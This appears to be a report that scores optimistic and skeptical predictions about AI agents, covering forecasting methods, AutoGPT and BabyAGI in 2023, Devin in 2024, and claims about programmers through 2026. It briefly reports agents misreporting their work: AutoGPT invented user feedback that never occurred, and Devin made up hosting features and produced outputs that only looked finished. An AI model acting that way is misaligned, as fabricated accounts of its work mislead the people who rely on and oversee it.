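# Overoptimistic predictions about AI agents, and how they compare with the skeptics'

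## How to score optimists and skeptics by the same rules

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to predict text) that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or code editor, taking many steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. Between 2023 and 2025, company leaders, developers and forecasters predicted that agents would soon act as general workers, write nearly all code or replace staff. Over the same period, others predicted that agents would stay too unreliable for serious work, or that the approach could never succeed. In this report, an "optimist" is anyone who expected agents to succeed sooner or more fully than others did, including people who feared that outcome. A "skeptic" is anyone who expected agents to fail, stay unreliable or arrive much later.

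The definition of an agent took years to settle. The programmer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter before adopting one close to the wording above in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025). In that definition, the model requests an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Willison warned that business people often use the word to mean a replacement for a member of staff, which he still called science fiction in September 2025. So a prediction that "agents will arrive" in some year can come true in the engineers' sense even if no agent can replace an employee.

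Failed predictions are easy to find in either camp, but a list from one camp shows very little without the other's record beside it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gathered thousands of forecasts from political experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Reason's *Study Finds Liberal Pundits More Accurate Than Conservatives*, the hopeful experts gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time. The gloomy experts did slightly worse, giving 70% to bleak scenarios that happened 12% of the time. Someone who saw only the hopeful experts' record would conclude that gloom is the safer guide.

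In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) applied the same tools to optimists, such as the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference that founded the field, and to skeptics, such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. They found that the Dartmouth forecasts should have been more reliable by every reasonable measure, since they came from the leading experts, but that Dreyfus, an outsider, was far closer to the truth. One pair of cases doesn't justify favoring outsiders in general, but it is a good reason to leave a speaker's credentials out of the scoring.

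### The score entry

An invented case shows what to record. In January 2024 an optimist gives an 80% chance that agents will handle an airline's refund requests by July 2024. July comes and they do not. A year later they do. The score entry is:

A claim made in January 2024 implied an 80% probability that agents would handle an airline's refund requests by July 2024. The claim is scored as false by its deadline because agents didn't do this until July 2025. They took 18 months rather than the predicted six, so the slippage ratio is 3.

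The claim needs the most care, because people rarely word it in a way that can be tested. Armstrong and colleagues advise looking for the most reasonable version that evidence could refute, without broadening arguments the grader dislikes or narrowing those the grader favors. Often more than one version is reasonable, and each gets its own verdict. On a strict reading, "handle refund requests" could mean that agents settle every request with no employee involved. On a generous reading, it could mean that they settle most requests while an employee approves the payments. A single verdict would mostly reflect how charitable the grader is. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a review of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, pointed out that charitable readers tend to pass a vague prediction and less charitable readers tend to fail it. Graders can check for bias by asking whether they would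 give the same verdict if the other camp had made the claim.

Deadlines can be just as vague. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* surveyed American intelligence analysts and policy officials and found no agreement on "next few years": 19% took it to mean two to three years, 30% two to four and 34% two to five. A strict reading of the phrase therefore ends after three years and a generous one after five.

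The verdict as dated records only whether the prediction had come true by its deadline, and someone other than the forecaster should give it. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess Kurzweil's predictions, the predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own grading of them was very inaccurate. Companies' reports on their own forecasts deserve the same caution.

Later arrival and the slippage ratio distinguish a late success from a failure. The ratio is the time the event took divided by the time predicted. The airline's agents took 18 months against a predicted 6, so the ratio is 3. If the event still hasn't happened, the ratio is a minimum that grows over time. For example, a 12-month forecast made in January 2025 and still unfulfilled in December 2026 had a ratio of at least 1.9. The ratio works for skeptics too. If a skeptic predicts that something will take ten years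 and it takes two, the ratio is 0.2, which means the skeptic overestimated the time by a factor of five. The ratio ignores scale, since one month stretching to three and ten years stretching to thirty both give 3, so the entry also records the dates.

### Confidence

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. If a well-calibrated person says "70%" about many things, about 70% of them happen. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that when the experts he studied were 90% confident something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time. Nobody can judge calibration from one forecast, because an event with an 80% chance fails to occur one time in five.

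The Brier score can be calculated even for a single forecast. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A person's score is the average over all their forecasts, and lower is better. The optimist in the invented case said 80% and the event did not happen by the deadline, so the optimist scores 0.8² = 0.64. A skeptic who had said 10% would score 0.1² = 0.01. Saying 50% every time always scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher score would have done better by doing that.

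The score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a rule that forecasters could not exploit by misstating their beliefs, and squaring the gap between forecast and outcome achieves this. (His version counted rain and no rain separately, so its numbers are double today's.) Suppose a chief executive privately believes that a product has a 70% chance of shipping on time. Saying 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Announcing 90% raises it to 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%, and announcing certainty raises it to 0.30. Executives may have commercial reasons to sound surer than they are, but the score measures what they told the public, because that is what the public had to plan around.

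Most public claims don't state a probability, so scoring them requires a fixed scale for wording. "Will" counts as 90%, "probably" as 70% and "may" as 50%, while "will not" counts as 10%, "probably not" as 30% and "may not" as 50%.

| Wording | Probability of the event | Cost if it happens | Cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| "will" | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| "probably" | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| "may" | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
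| "probably not" | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| "will not" | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The main support for these figures is Wark's survey, whose 303 respondents mostly placed "will" between 90% and 100%, "probably" between 60% and 80%, and "may" between 40% and 60%. Their most common answer for "will" was 100%, so scoring it as 90% is lenient towards people who said "will" and were wrong. A newer survey, *Perception of Probability Words*, gives 60% to 75% for "probably", close to Wark's range.

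The meaning of other words varies much more. In 1951 American intelligence officials agreed to call a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalled that when he later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent also wrote that "may" expresses no odds, only that something is neither certain nor impossible. Scoring it at 50% credits the speaker with an estimate they may never have made. Collins's *How likely is “likely”?* describes a survey in which even "likely" ranged from 55% to 90%.

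Any ranking of the two camps therefore has to hold when the probabilities assigned to words like "will" change. Suppose an optimist makes three "will" claims, and two come true. If "will" means 90%, the optimist's average Brier score is 0.28, worse than the 0.25 for a coin flip. If it means 75%, a fair allowance for salesmanship, the score is 0.23, better than a coin flip. If a change of that size reverses the ranking of the camps, the ranking reflects the choice of probabilities rather than the quality of the forecasts.

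Luck can also distort averages from small samples. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform, the community averaged a score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. When Metaculus staff simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd on the same questions, it scored worse than that nearly a quarter of the time, through bad luck alone. With only a dozen claims per camp, luck matters even more, so only a large gap between the camps' averages means much.

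### Which claims to count

Someone who makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 90 right is perfectly calibrated, with an average squared error of 0.09. A critic who lists only the ten failures can make the same person look wrong every time, with an average squared error of 0.81. The list would be accurate, but it would prove nothing about the person's overall accuracy because it includes only failures. A list of skeptics' blunders has the same flaw, and yearly lists of predictions can have it unintentionally.

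The remedy is to choose claims by what people said, how specific it was and how widely it circulated at the time, and to include the bullish claims that came true. In *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues did this properly for American political commentators. They drew the names and the newspaper columns at random, converted the wording to a scale from 1 to 5, and had two people code each commentator separately. Nobody can draw at random from everything people said about AI agents, and anyone who chooses in December 2026 already knows how most of it turned out. Choosing the most famous predictions is also unreliable, since some are famous because they failed. But a grader can look up what else the same people predicted and count that too.

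Donaldson and colleagues used random selection, but several of their best performers still owed their scores partly to easy predictions, such as one that the government would establish oversight of the economy. With AI agents, the easy prediction is "not this year". Most dramatic things do not happen in most years, so someone who predicts this each January will build up a good record even if they know nothing about the subject. *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*, written by a participant in one of Tetlock's later forecasting contests, recommends leaning towards no change as a beginner's first tool. Contest questions tend to be about whatever is in the news, and news coverage makes change seem more likely than it is.

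For this reason, we have to compare both camps with a status-quo forecast, which always predicts that nothing dramatic will happen by the deadline. If that forecast gives the event a 10% chance, the same probability we assigned to "will not", its penalty in the airline case is 0.01, the same as the skeptic's. The skeptic was right in that case but showed no more insight than the rule. According to Cato Unbound, Tetlock's experts did slightly worse on average than simple formulas that always predicted more of the same. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins relays a partial defense from the economist Bryan Caplan, that Tetlock's questions were hard and experts might do better on easier ones, but he still regards the formulas as the right baseline.

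In AI, however, forecasters can beat the status-quo forecast. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, about 32% of 4,215 AI questions ended in "yes", according to *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*. If every "yes" meant that something notable had happened, which is only roughly true, the status-quo forecast would be right about two-thirds of the time. Its average penalty would still be 0.27, slightly worse than the penalty for answering 50% to every question.

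"More of the same" can also mean that a trend continues, and the best-known trend for agents rises steeply. It tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed human experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and ran the models on the same tasks. For each model they fitted a curve of success rate against human time, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Anyone who extended that trend would have predicted a great deal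 of change.

Forecasters and journalists often misread time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run, since agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can complete. A long run can even be a sign of trouble. In an example from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), repeated failures turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do an office worker's daily job. METR's tasks are tidy and self-contained, and its human testers start with as little background as a new hire, while real work usually involves other people and goals that no program can grade. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A rising time horizon is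 therefore good evidence for judging claims about software tasks but weak evidence for judging claims about replacing staff.

### "By this date" and "never"

A dated prediction can fail and later come true, as the one about the airline's agents did. "Agents will never handle refund requests" can't be confirmed, because it stays open until agents handle them, and then it is refuted. It still counts as a prediction, since it rules out some futures, and some such predictions have proved wrong. Armstrong and colleagues quote a Boeing engineer who said of the company's 247, an airliner with room for ten people, that nobody would ever build a bigger plane.

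The fairer way to grade a "never" is to count it as a confident miss, at 0.81, if events refute it, and to report the number still open beside the average. If graders instead gave "never" a small credit for each year without a refutation, skeptics could collect points indefinitely for one sentence. If they graded only the refuted ones, without reporting the open ones, every "never" in the record would be a failure, which is selection by outcome again. Neither refuted nor open "never" predictions have a slippage ratio, because the speaker named no time to divide by. The same treatment applies to an optimist's undated promise that agents will do a job "eventually", which events can confirm but never refute.

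## AutoGPT and BabyAGI, 2023

The first AI agents to draw a mass audience appeared within days of each other. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer in Edinburgh, published AutoGPT on March 30, 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, its strongest language model at the time. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, released BabyAGI on April 2. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* pointed out that month that neither project involved training a model. Both programs repeatedly called OpenAI's existing models. That would be enough if GPT-4 could already do long pieces of work and only needed someone to type the prompts.

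### How the loops worked

An AutoGPT user starts by naming an agent and giving it a role and some goals. In an example from the project's own page, which Digital Trends described, "Chef-GPT" had to come up with an original recipe for an upcoming event such as Easter and save it as a file. The program then goes round a loop:

1. It sends GPT-4 a prompt containing the goals and a list of available commands, such as searching the web, writing a file or running code.
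2. GPT-4 replies with thoughts, reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command to carry out next.
3. The user approves the command, or has approved a batch of steps in advance, and the program executes it.
4. The program stores the result in a database.
5. It builds the next prompt from the goals and whichever stored results look most relevant, and returns to step 2.

*Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) reproduces one turn of this loop. The agent's goal was to build a website for to-do lists. The first step in its plan was to check for updates to Vue, a web programming framework. It entered "None" under "criticism" and issued a command to search Google for the latest version. GPT-4 itself retains nothing between turns, so it has no access to an earlier result unless the program includes it in the prompt.

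BabyAGI worked from a task list. According to *babyagi*, the notes Nakajima published with the code, the program takes the first task, has the model complete it, stores the result, and then has the model add new tasks and reorder the list. In Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*, Nakajima said he had copied his own working day, in which he does the first item in the morning, adds tasks as they come up and reprioritizes at night. The program had 105 lines of code, against about 7,300 for AutoGPT. But the original version could only write text, so it often described how someone might do a task instead of doing it. LangChain's *BabyAGI*, the documentation for a later version, warns that without added tools the program lists tasks but gets no concrete results.

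### What people claimed

Richards made the stronger claims of the two developers. According to Gizmodo, he tweeted on April 1 that AutoGPT could now write and run its own code, allowing it to "recursively debug, develop and self-improve". *Auto-GPT*, the project page of his company, Significant Gravitas, advertised a program that would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". Further down, the page called the program "just an experiment" that might not perform well in real business settings, and asked anyone who found otherwise to share the results.

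Nakajima claimed less for his program, BabyAGI. A friend had half-jokingly suggested the name, which refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across intellectual work in general. Nakajima wrote in his notes that he did not mean to imply the program was AGI.

Most investors hedged their predictions. Sequoia Capital, which had backed LangChain, a maker of tools for building agents, wrote that agents might be a lasting shift with a glimmer of AGI, or another moment among many. In another article from that spring, it called the demos cherry-picked and said that agents planned better than they acted. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI developers whose author also gives investing advice, was bolder: "The fifth killer app is here, and it is Autonomous Agents." Yet in the same article, the newsletter compared agents with self-driving cars in about 2015 and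 expected people to hand over control gradually during the next decade.

Much of the excitement came from the press and social media. Christian collected tweets from that April, one of which called AutoGPT "the next BIG thing in AI". KDnuggets' *Baby AGI* (2023) was subtitled "The Birth of a Fully Autonomous AI", but it ended by recommending such tools for menial work like data entry. Fast Company wrote of an important step toward AGI, but added that BabyAGI itself was not generally intelligent.

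Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, told Fortune's readers that BabyAGI was "definitely not AGI". He also wrote that they could use it to "create and run a content marketing business", but reported later in the article that Nakajima's original version did not act on its own answers. Kahn was right about AGI but too optimistic about the software's ability to do ordinary work, which mattered more to anyone thinking of using it. Nathan Benaich of Air Street Capital, one of the investors he interviewed, was more careful. Benaich saw "an exciting opportunity" but said that much would depend on how robust agents proved across a wide range of tasks.

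The claims that AutoGPT was close to AGI came mostly from individuals online, and at least one was far weaker than it sounded. A blogger suggested that AutoGPT might already be an AGI system, but gave only a 1% chance that people would one day look back and see that it had all the necessary components. If that prediction turns out false, the Brier penalty is 0.0001, so it hardly counts as hype. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *On AutoGPT* (2023) went much further, writing that once AutoGPT's creators had cut out its ineffective actions and costs had come down, "we'll probably have a full-on AGI". This claim can't be scored because it has no date or agreed test.

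AutoGPT's popularity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, made claims like these seem more credible. Users there can "star" a project, much like bookmarking it, so stars measure curiosity. Xiao counted 44,000 stars for AutoGPT in seven days. According to Sequoia, it passed 100,000 on April 21, when BabyAGI had 12,000. Mowshowitz looked that month for things people had accomplished with AutoGPT and found almost nothing beyond some reports of useful market research. By the end of 2023 most people had abandoned both programs, according to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025). AutoGPT's star count kept rising, reaching 188,200 in late November 2026, according to Trendshift's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT*.

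### Why the loops failed

A reviewer at Tom's Hardware tried both programs over a couple of weeks and found no practical use that either handled well. The most successful AutoGPT session took 45 minutes and dozens of steps to build a three-page website for an invented company. The reviewer had specified that the company collected no user data, but the privacy policy AutoGPT wrote said the company might collect names and addresses. In another session, AutoGPT proposed testing a tutorial on a group of users. Ten seconds later it produced a barely changed draft, supposedly based on their feedback, though no users had tested it. When asked for five Windows tutorials, BabyAGI wrote the first, changed the whole list and started again at number one, and it kept doing this until the reviewer stopped it.

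Limited context helps explain the repetition. The version of GPT-4 that Xiao described could handle 8,000 tokens at a time (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). This limit had to cover the goals, the instructions, anything the program retrieved from storage and the reply. If the program failed to retrieve the record of a finished task, it would treat the task as new. Sully Omar, a developer in Vancouver, told Fast Company that agents could not recognize that they had already done something and were going in a loop. His agent, meant to research the market for waterproof shoes, strayed onto the subject of shoelaces.

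Every repeated step also cost money. Xiao assumed that each step used all 8,000 tokens in the context window, with 80% going to the prompt, at $0.03 per 1,000 tokens, and 20% to the reply, at $0.06. At those prices a step cost about $0.29, and a small task of 50 steps cost $14.40. A nearly identical second task cost the same again, because AutoGPT could not save a successful sequence of actions for reuse. This estimate is on the high side, since many steps would not have filled the window and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 was cheaper. The Tom's Hardware reviewer put the cost of a request at as little as a fraction of a cent. But some users reported leaving AutoGPT running all night and finding it still stuck in a loop in the morning.

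### The arithmetic of compounding error

Even an agent that never gets stuck will struggle with long tasks. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and all of them have to go right. The chance of finishing is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, an agent finishes a 20-step task 36% of the time. Small differences in reliability have large effects:

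| Success per step | Finishes 20 steps | Finishes 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% |

These percentages are illustrative and were not measured on AutoGPT. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often aren't. Suppose every step succeeds on half of all tasks, while each step succeeds 90% of the time on the other half. The average is still 95% per step, but the agent finishes 56% of its 20-step tasks instead of the 36% given by the formula, because its errors are concentrated in the hard tasks.

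The more important assumption is that the agent never corrects an error. If an agent with 95% success per step notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its effective success rate rises to 97.5% per step, and it finishes 60% of 20-step tasks. If it repairs nine in ten mistakes, it finishes 90%. Skeptics later used the calculation without corrections to argue that agents could never be reliable, but that conclusion depends on agents staying bad at repairing their mistakes.

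AutoGPT and BabyAGI were bad at long tasks in 2023, and researchers already had an explanation. Understanding AI traces it to work that Stephane Ross began around 2009 as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. Ross trained a neural network to drive a car in a video game by imitating his own play. He drove well, so his recordings contained few examples of steering back from the edge of the road. When the network drifted a little, it faced a situation it had rarely seen, so it made a worse mistake and drifted further, until the car left the track. GPT-4 had learned mainly by imitating human text, and Understanding AI suggests that AutoGPT and BabyAGI went off course in much the same way. A longer task gave the model more chances to make a small error, and each error made the next one more likely.

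### Why similar loops worked later

Ross solved his problem by letting the network drive while he recorded what he would have done at each moment. This gave the network examples of recovering from mistakes, and after a few laps the car stayed on the track. Nobody could hire enough people to correct a language model this way, so AI companies made more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. *Teaching AI to reason* describes a version in which a model gets a problem such as a math puzzle and writes out its reasoning step by step, and the training depends on whether the answer is correct.

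Reinforcement learning suits math and programming because software can check the answers. According to a passage Willison posted in April 2025, a newer use is for questions that a model can answer only by running several searches. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, could write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering. Without reinforcement learning, according to Understanding AI, a model would have become more likely to go wrong the longer it went on.

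The experience of StackBlitz, a software company, suggests that better models made more difference than better loops. In early 2024 it tried to build a product to turn a user's prompt into a working app, but the models' code was not accurate enough. When its developers tested a new generation of models mid-year, the idea worked, and the product became Bolt.new. This account comes from the chief executive, but it is close to a controlled comparison because the same company tried the same idea with different models.

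According to Understanding AI, the first agents that could consistently complete complex, multi-step work appeared in the second half of 2024. They included coding agents, and research agents that spent five to ten minutes gathering material for a report. Time horizons kept growing after that. *From AutoGPT to OpenClaw*, a 2026 retrospective, describes the new wave of excitement as a repeat of 2023, except that "this time the agents actually work".

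The design proved sound, and agents still run in the same kind of loop. VIPS's *BabyAGI (Original 2023)* credits Nakajima's script with teaching the pattern to thousands of developers. But Richards and Nakajima did not invent the pattern. Latent Space lists several forerunners, including ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools.

The claims made in 2023 hold up less well because they were about what the loop could do with that year's models. Many people blamed the failures on flaws in the surrounding software. Omar expected developers to find ways to keep agents on track, and even Mowshowitz, who called AutoGPT overhyped, thought the looping problem was "easy enough to fix". Months of tinkering did not make the programs reliable, and users gave up on them.

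Mowshowitz's other forecasts were mostly better. He expected AutoGPT to remain severely limited in the short term, successful agents to stick to narrower tasks, and performance to improve greatly with the next generation of models. He guessed that agents would start to matter economically with a model at the level of "GPT-4.5", or in "something like a year" if such a model took too long to arrive. He also predicted that by the end of 2023 there would be agents loose on the internet that nobody could control or shut down. That prediction appears to have been wrong, since OpenAI could stop an agent built on GPT-4 by closing the account behind it.

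### Score entry

AutoGPT's project page gave no deadline for its claim about "whatever goal you set", but people could download the program immediately, so the claim should have been true on release. Read strictly, the phrase includes goals like BabyAGI's default objective, solving world hunger, which no agent could achieve by December 2026. A generous reading covers only ordinary multi-step tasks, completed from a goal alone. The page's wording is equivalent to "will", which counts as a 90% probability. The claim was false on either reading, so its Brier score is 0.81. Counting the page's warning that the program "may not perform well" would lower the probability to 50% and the score to 0.25.

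A claim made in spring 2023 implied a 90% probability that AutoGPT could complete ordinary multi-step tasks on release. The claim was false. Other agents first completed such tasks consistently in the second half of 2024, about a year and a half later. The claim has no slippage ratio because its deadline was immediate.

In April 2023, Mowshowitz made a guess that implied a 70% probability that agents would matter economically by about April 2024. They did not, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.49. If commercial products such as Bolt.new count, agents took about 18 months to matter economically instead of the predicted 12, a slippage ratio of about 1.5.

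## Devin and the AI software engineer, 2024

On March 12, 2024, a startup called Cognition announced Devin, the next agent after AutoGPT to attract comparable attention. AutoGPT's project page had promised to achieve any goal a user set, whereas Devin was aimed at a single profession. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (2024), by Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, described it as "a tireless, skilled teammate" that could carry out engineering work involving thousands of decisions, using its own command line, code editor and web browser. Wu's examples included deploying apps, fixing bugs in established projects and training AI models. On X, Cognition (2024) added that Devin had passed practical engineering interviews from leading AI companies and completed paid jobs on Upwork, a website for freelancers.

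Wu expected engineers to review Devin's work and spend their own time on more interesting problems, but did not say it would replace programmers. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, went further, calling Devin the first demo of any agent that seemed to reach human level and work reliably. Mowshowitz, who had thought AutoGPT overhyped, wrote in *Introducing Devin* that he assumed all the demos were cherry-picked.

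### What the SWE-bench score measured

Unlike AutoGPT's developers, Cognition published a test result. Devin had resolved 13.86% of the problems it attempted on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming work. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), the benchmark contains 2,294 problems from popular open-source Python projects. Each one pairs an issue, meaning a bug report or feature request on GitHub, with the code change that resolved it. The system gets the issue and the project's code from before that change, and must write its own. The graders then run the project's automated tests, at least one of which failed before the original change and passed after it. The system gets credit only if every test passes.

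Cognition ran Devin on a random quarter of the benchmark and reported that it solved 79 of 570 issues (13.9%), with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Devin received one standard prompt, no further human input and at most 45 minutes per issue. Cognition removed later versions of the code so that Devin could not copy the official fix, and checked its successful runs by hand for signs that it had found the answer online.

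The best earlier result was 4.80%, from a language model that was told which files to edit. Without that help, the best was 1.96%. But those models could only write a change, whereas Devin could also run the code, read the error messages and try again. In one case it copied a faulty suggestion from the issue, then corrected the mistake after the tests failed. AutoGPT had no such feedback when its privacy policy contradicted its instructions. Cognition acknowledged that the systems were not strictly comparable, so the gap reflects the value of feedback as well as any improvement in the underlying model.

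SWE-bench can be too easy or too hard. The models inside Devin had been trained on code from the well-known projects in the benchmark, as had the models Cognition compared it with. But one problem required an error message with exact wording that nobody could have guessed from the issue. When Cognition showed Devin the tests in advance, it solved 23% of a sample of 100 problems.

The benchmark also leaves out much of an engineer's job. Each task starts after someone has noticed a problem and written it down, and the tests don't check whether a colleague could understand or maintain the new code. Even on these narrower tasks, Devin failed to resolve about six in seven issues. Cognition reported the score openly, but it was weak evidence for calling Devin a software engineer.

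### The Upwork video

Cognition's evidence for the freelance work was a video in which Devin wrote and debugged code to run a computer vision model, then compiled a report. In April 2024 Carl Brown, a software engineer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, published a rebuttal arguing that the customer had asked for setup instructions, not code, and that Devin had been fixing errors in files it had apparently created. According to ITPro's *The world's 'first AI software engineer' isn't living up to expectations*, Brown did the job in 36 minutes, while Devin spent six hours and failed. Cognition had not replied to ITPro's request for comment by publication. Devin may have completed other Upwork jobs, but the job Cognition chose to show the public is poor evidence that it did.

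### Twenty tasks at Answer.AI

Devin went on general sale in December 2024, starting at $500 a month according to Futurism. Three developers at the AI company Answer.AI then spent a month giving it real work. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) reported three successes, 14 failures and three inconclusive results:

| Kind of task | Success | Failure | Inconclusive |
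|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Do research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analyze existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modify an existing project | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Devin did well on its first task, which was to move a database into a spreadsheet. It read the documentation for two services and guided its user through the necessary settings, and the task took only a few minutes of human attention. Devin also built a planet tracker from instructions sent by phone.

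Many of the failures resembled those of 2023. Devin got stuck trying to read web pages when it was asked to collect an author's 25 latest papers. It spent more than a day on a deployment that the hosting service didn't support, and made up features that would have made it possible. Other results looked finished but were useless, such as a color theme that changed no colors. When Devin produced working code, the code was often so convoluted that the developers preferred to start again. One of them spent several hours trying to rescue a feature, then wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes.

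Husain and colleagues were most concerned that they could not predict which tasks Devin would succeed at. An assistant that fails on a known set of tasks is still useful for the rest, but with Devin they had to check everything it did.

Devin succeeded at three of the twenty tasks, a sample so small that its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%. Answer.AI's work was also unusual. Three of the five failed modifications involved nbdev, a tool for writing software in notebooks, which Devin never learned to use. But Devin did no better in a trial at another company, Liquid AI. *Testing Devin* (2024) describes ten tasks, which cost $212 in total, and Devin fully succeeded at only the simplest.

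Four months later, the same engineer still had the subscription. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) advised readers to expect Devin to do 30% to 50% of a job and to split large functions into smaller pieces that were easier to test. Part of the improvement therefore came from the user learning what to ask for.

### Devin and its rivals in 2026

*Devin's 2025 Performance Review*, published in November 2025 by Devin's maker, Cognition, reported that customers had merged 67% of Devin's pull requests (proposed code changes), up from 34% a year earlier. Devin did best on clearly specified tasks that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. It still could not handle an ambiguous project from start to finish, and it usually did worse when people changed the requirements partway through. Customers learn to assign tasks that suit Devin and may fix its code before accepting it, so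 a merge rate is more flattering than a trial like Answer.AI's, but the same measure still nearly doubled within a year.

Sales of Devin have since grown sharply. Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) put the company's annualized revenue at $492 million in May 2026 and almost $900 million in September. By December it exceeded $1.4 billion, according to Cognition (2026), and customers were merging 95% more Devin pull requests each day than in September. Those figures come from funding announcements, but some customers have confirmed heavy use. Shao (2026) reported in *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* that 14,000 engineers at Citigroup use Devin. The bank's chief executive told investors that it had brought work in-house and cut its spending on technology vendors by 30% in a year as a result.

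The newest version, Devin Bots, manages teams of Devin agents on projects lasting days or weeks, and contacts people when it needs a decision. It competes with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet, always-on general-purpose agents that can also write code. Both companies also supply some of the models Devin runs on. At Amazon, thousands of autonomous agents wrote every line of AWS Emulator's code, Goldberg (2026) reported in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator*.

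The benefits depend heavily on how people use the agents. Cognition quotes an engineer who calls a 10- to 15-fold gain in productivity "a lower bound". In Amazon's retail business, developers who added AI tools but kept their old habits gained only 10% to 30%, according to 智东西's *AWS连甩AI开发新品* (2026), a Chinese report from Amazon's developer conference. Teams that reorganized their code and had agents check their own work released software a median of four times as often. McKinsey, a consulting firm that now helps sell Devin, similarly warned in Dina's *Cognition and McKinsey team up to sell Devin to large companies* (2026) that scaling the product across 2,000 developers is "a completely different thing".

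Answer.AI's trial gave a fair account of Devin in January 2025 but was a poor guide to the next two years. Answer.AI had allowed for this, writing that it would stick with tools that left the developer in charge "for now".

### Two predictions about programmers

Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, made a prediction about the whole profession, telling a Goldman Sachs conference in 2023, "There's no programmers in five years". He argued that ChatGPT could already pass Google's exam for a high-level software engineer, even though it wasn't designed for programming. An exam has the same weakness as SWE-bench, because someone else has already defined the problem. Mostaque compared AI to a talented intern with a bad memory, and expected it to do more senior work once developers fixed its memory.

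Matt Garman was far more cautious. In June 2024, the month he became chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, he spoke to employees at an internal event. Business Insider obtained a recording and published his remarks that August. Shibu's *Amazon Cloud CEO Predicts a Future Where Most Software Engineers Don't Code* (2024) quotes him as saying that "24 months from now, or some amount of time", "it's possible that most developers are not coding". He said of the timing, "I can't exactly predict where it is".

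Garman, the head of AWS, had said that developers would spend more of their time working out what customers need and less of it writing code. *Amazon cloud chief* (2024) reported that he expected AI to create more opportunities for developers. Many people took his remarks as a forecast of mass layoffs. On Manifold, a play-money prediction site, someone opened the market *Will 50% or more of AWS developers stop coding for AWS*, which would resolve "yes" only if AWS laid off at least half its developers or moved them to other kinds of work. Traders put the chance at 10%.

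The claim about "not coding" is only worth testing if it means that most developers have stopped typing code themselves, or that most have lost their jobs. Developers already spent most of the day on something else. In December 2024, AWS said that developers reported coding for about one hour a day, according to Lake's *Amazon says developers spend 'just one hour per day' on actual coding* (2024).

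Typing had declined by June 2026, when the 24 months ended. According to GeekWire, AWS's head of agents noticed that new coding tools had made it easier for his teams to build a working demo than to write a planning document. In July, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) that the ability to review code mattered more than ever, because someone still had to catch the model's mistakes. Bishop reported in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (2026) that by November the company had revised its engineering guidelines to stress results for customers over how much AI engineers use.

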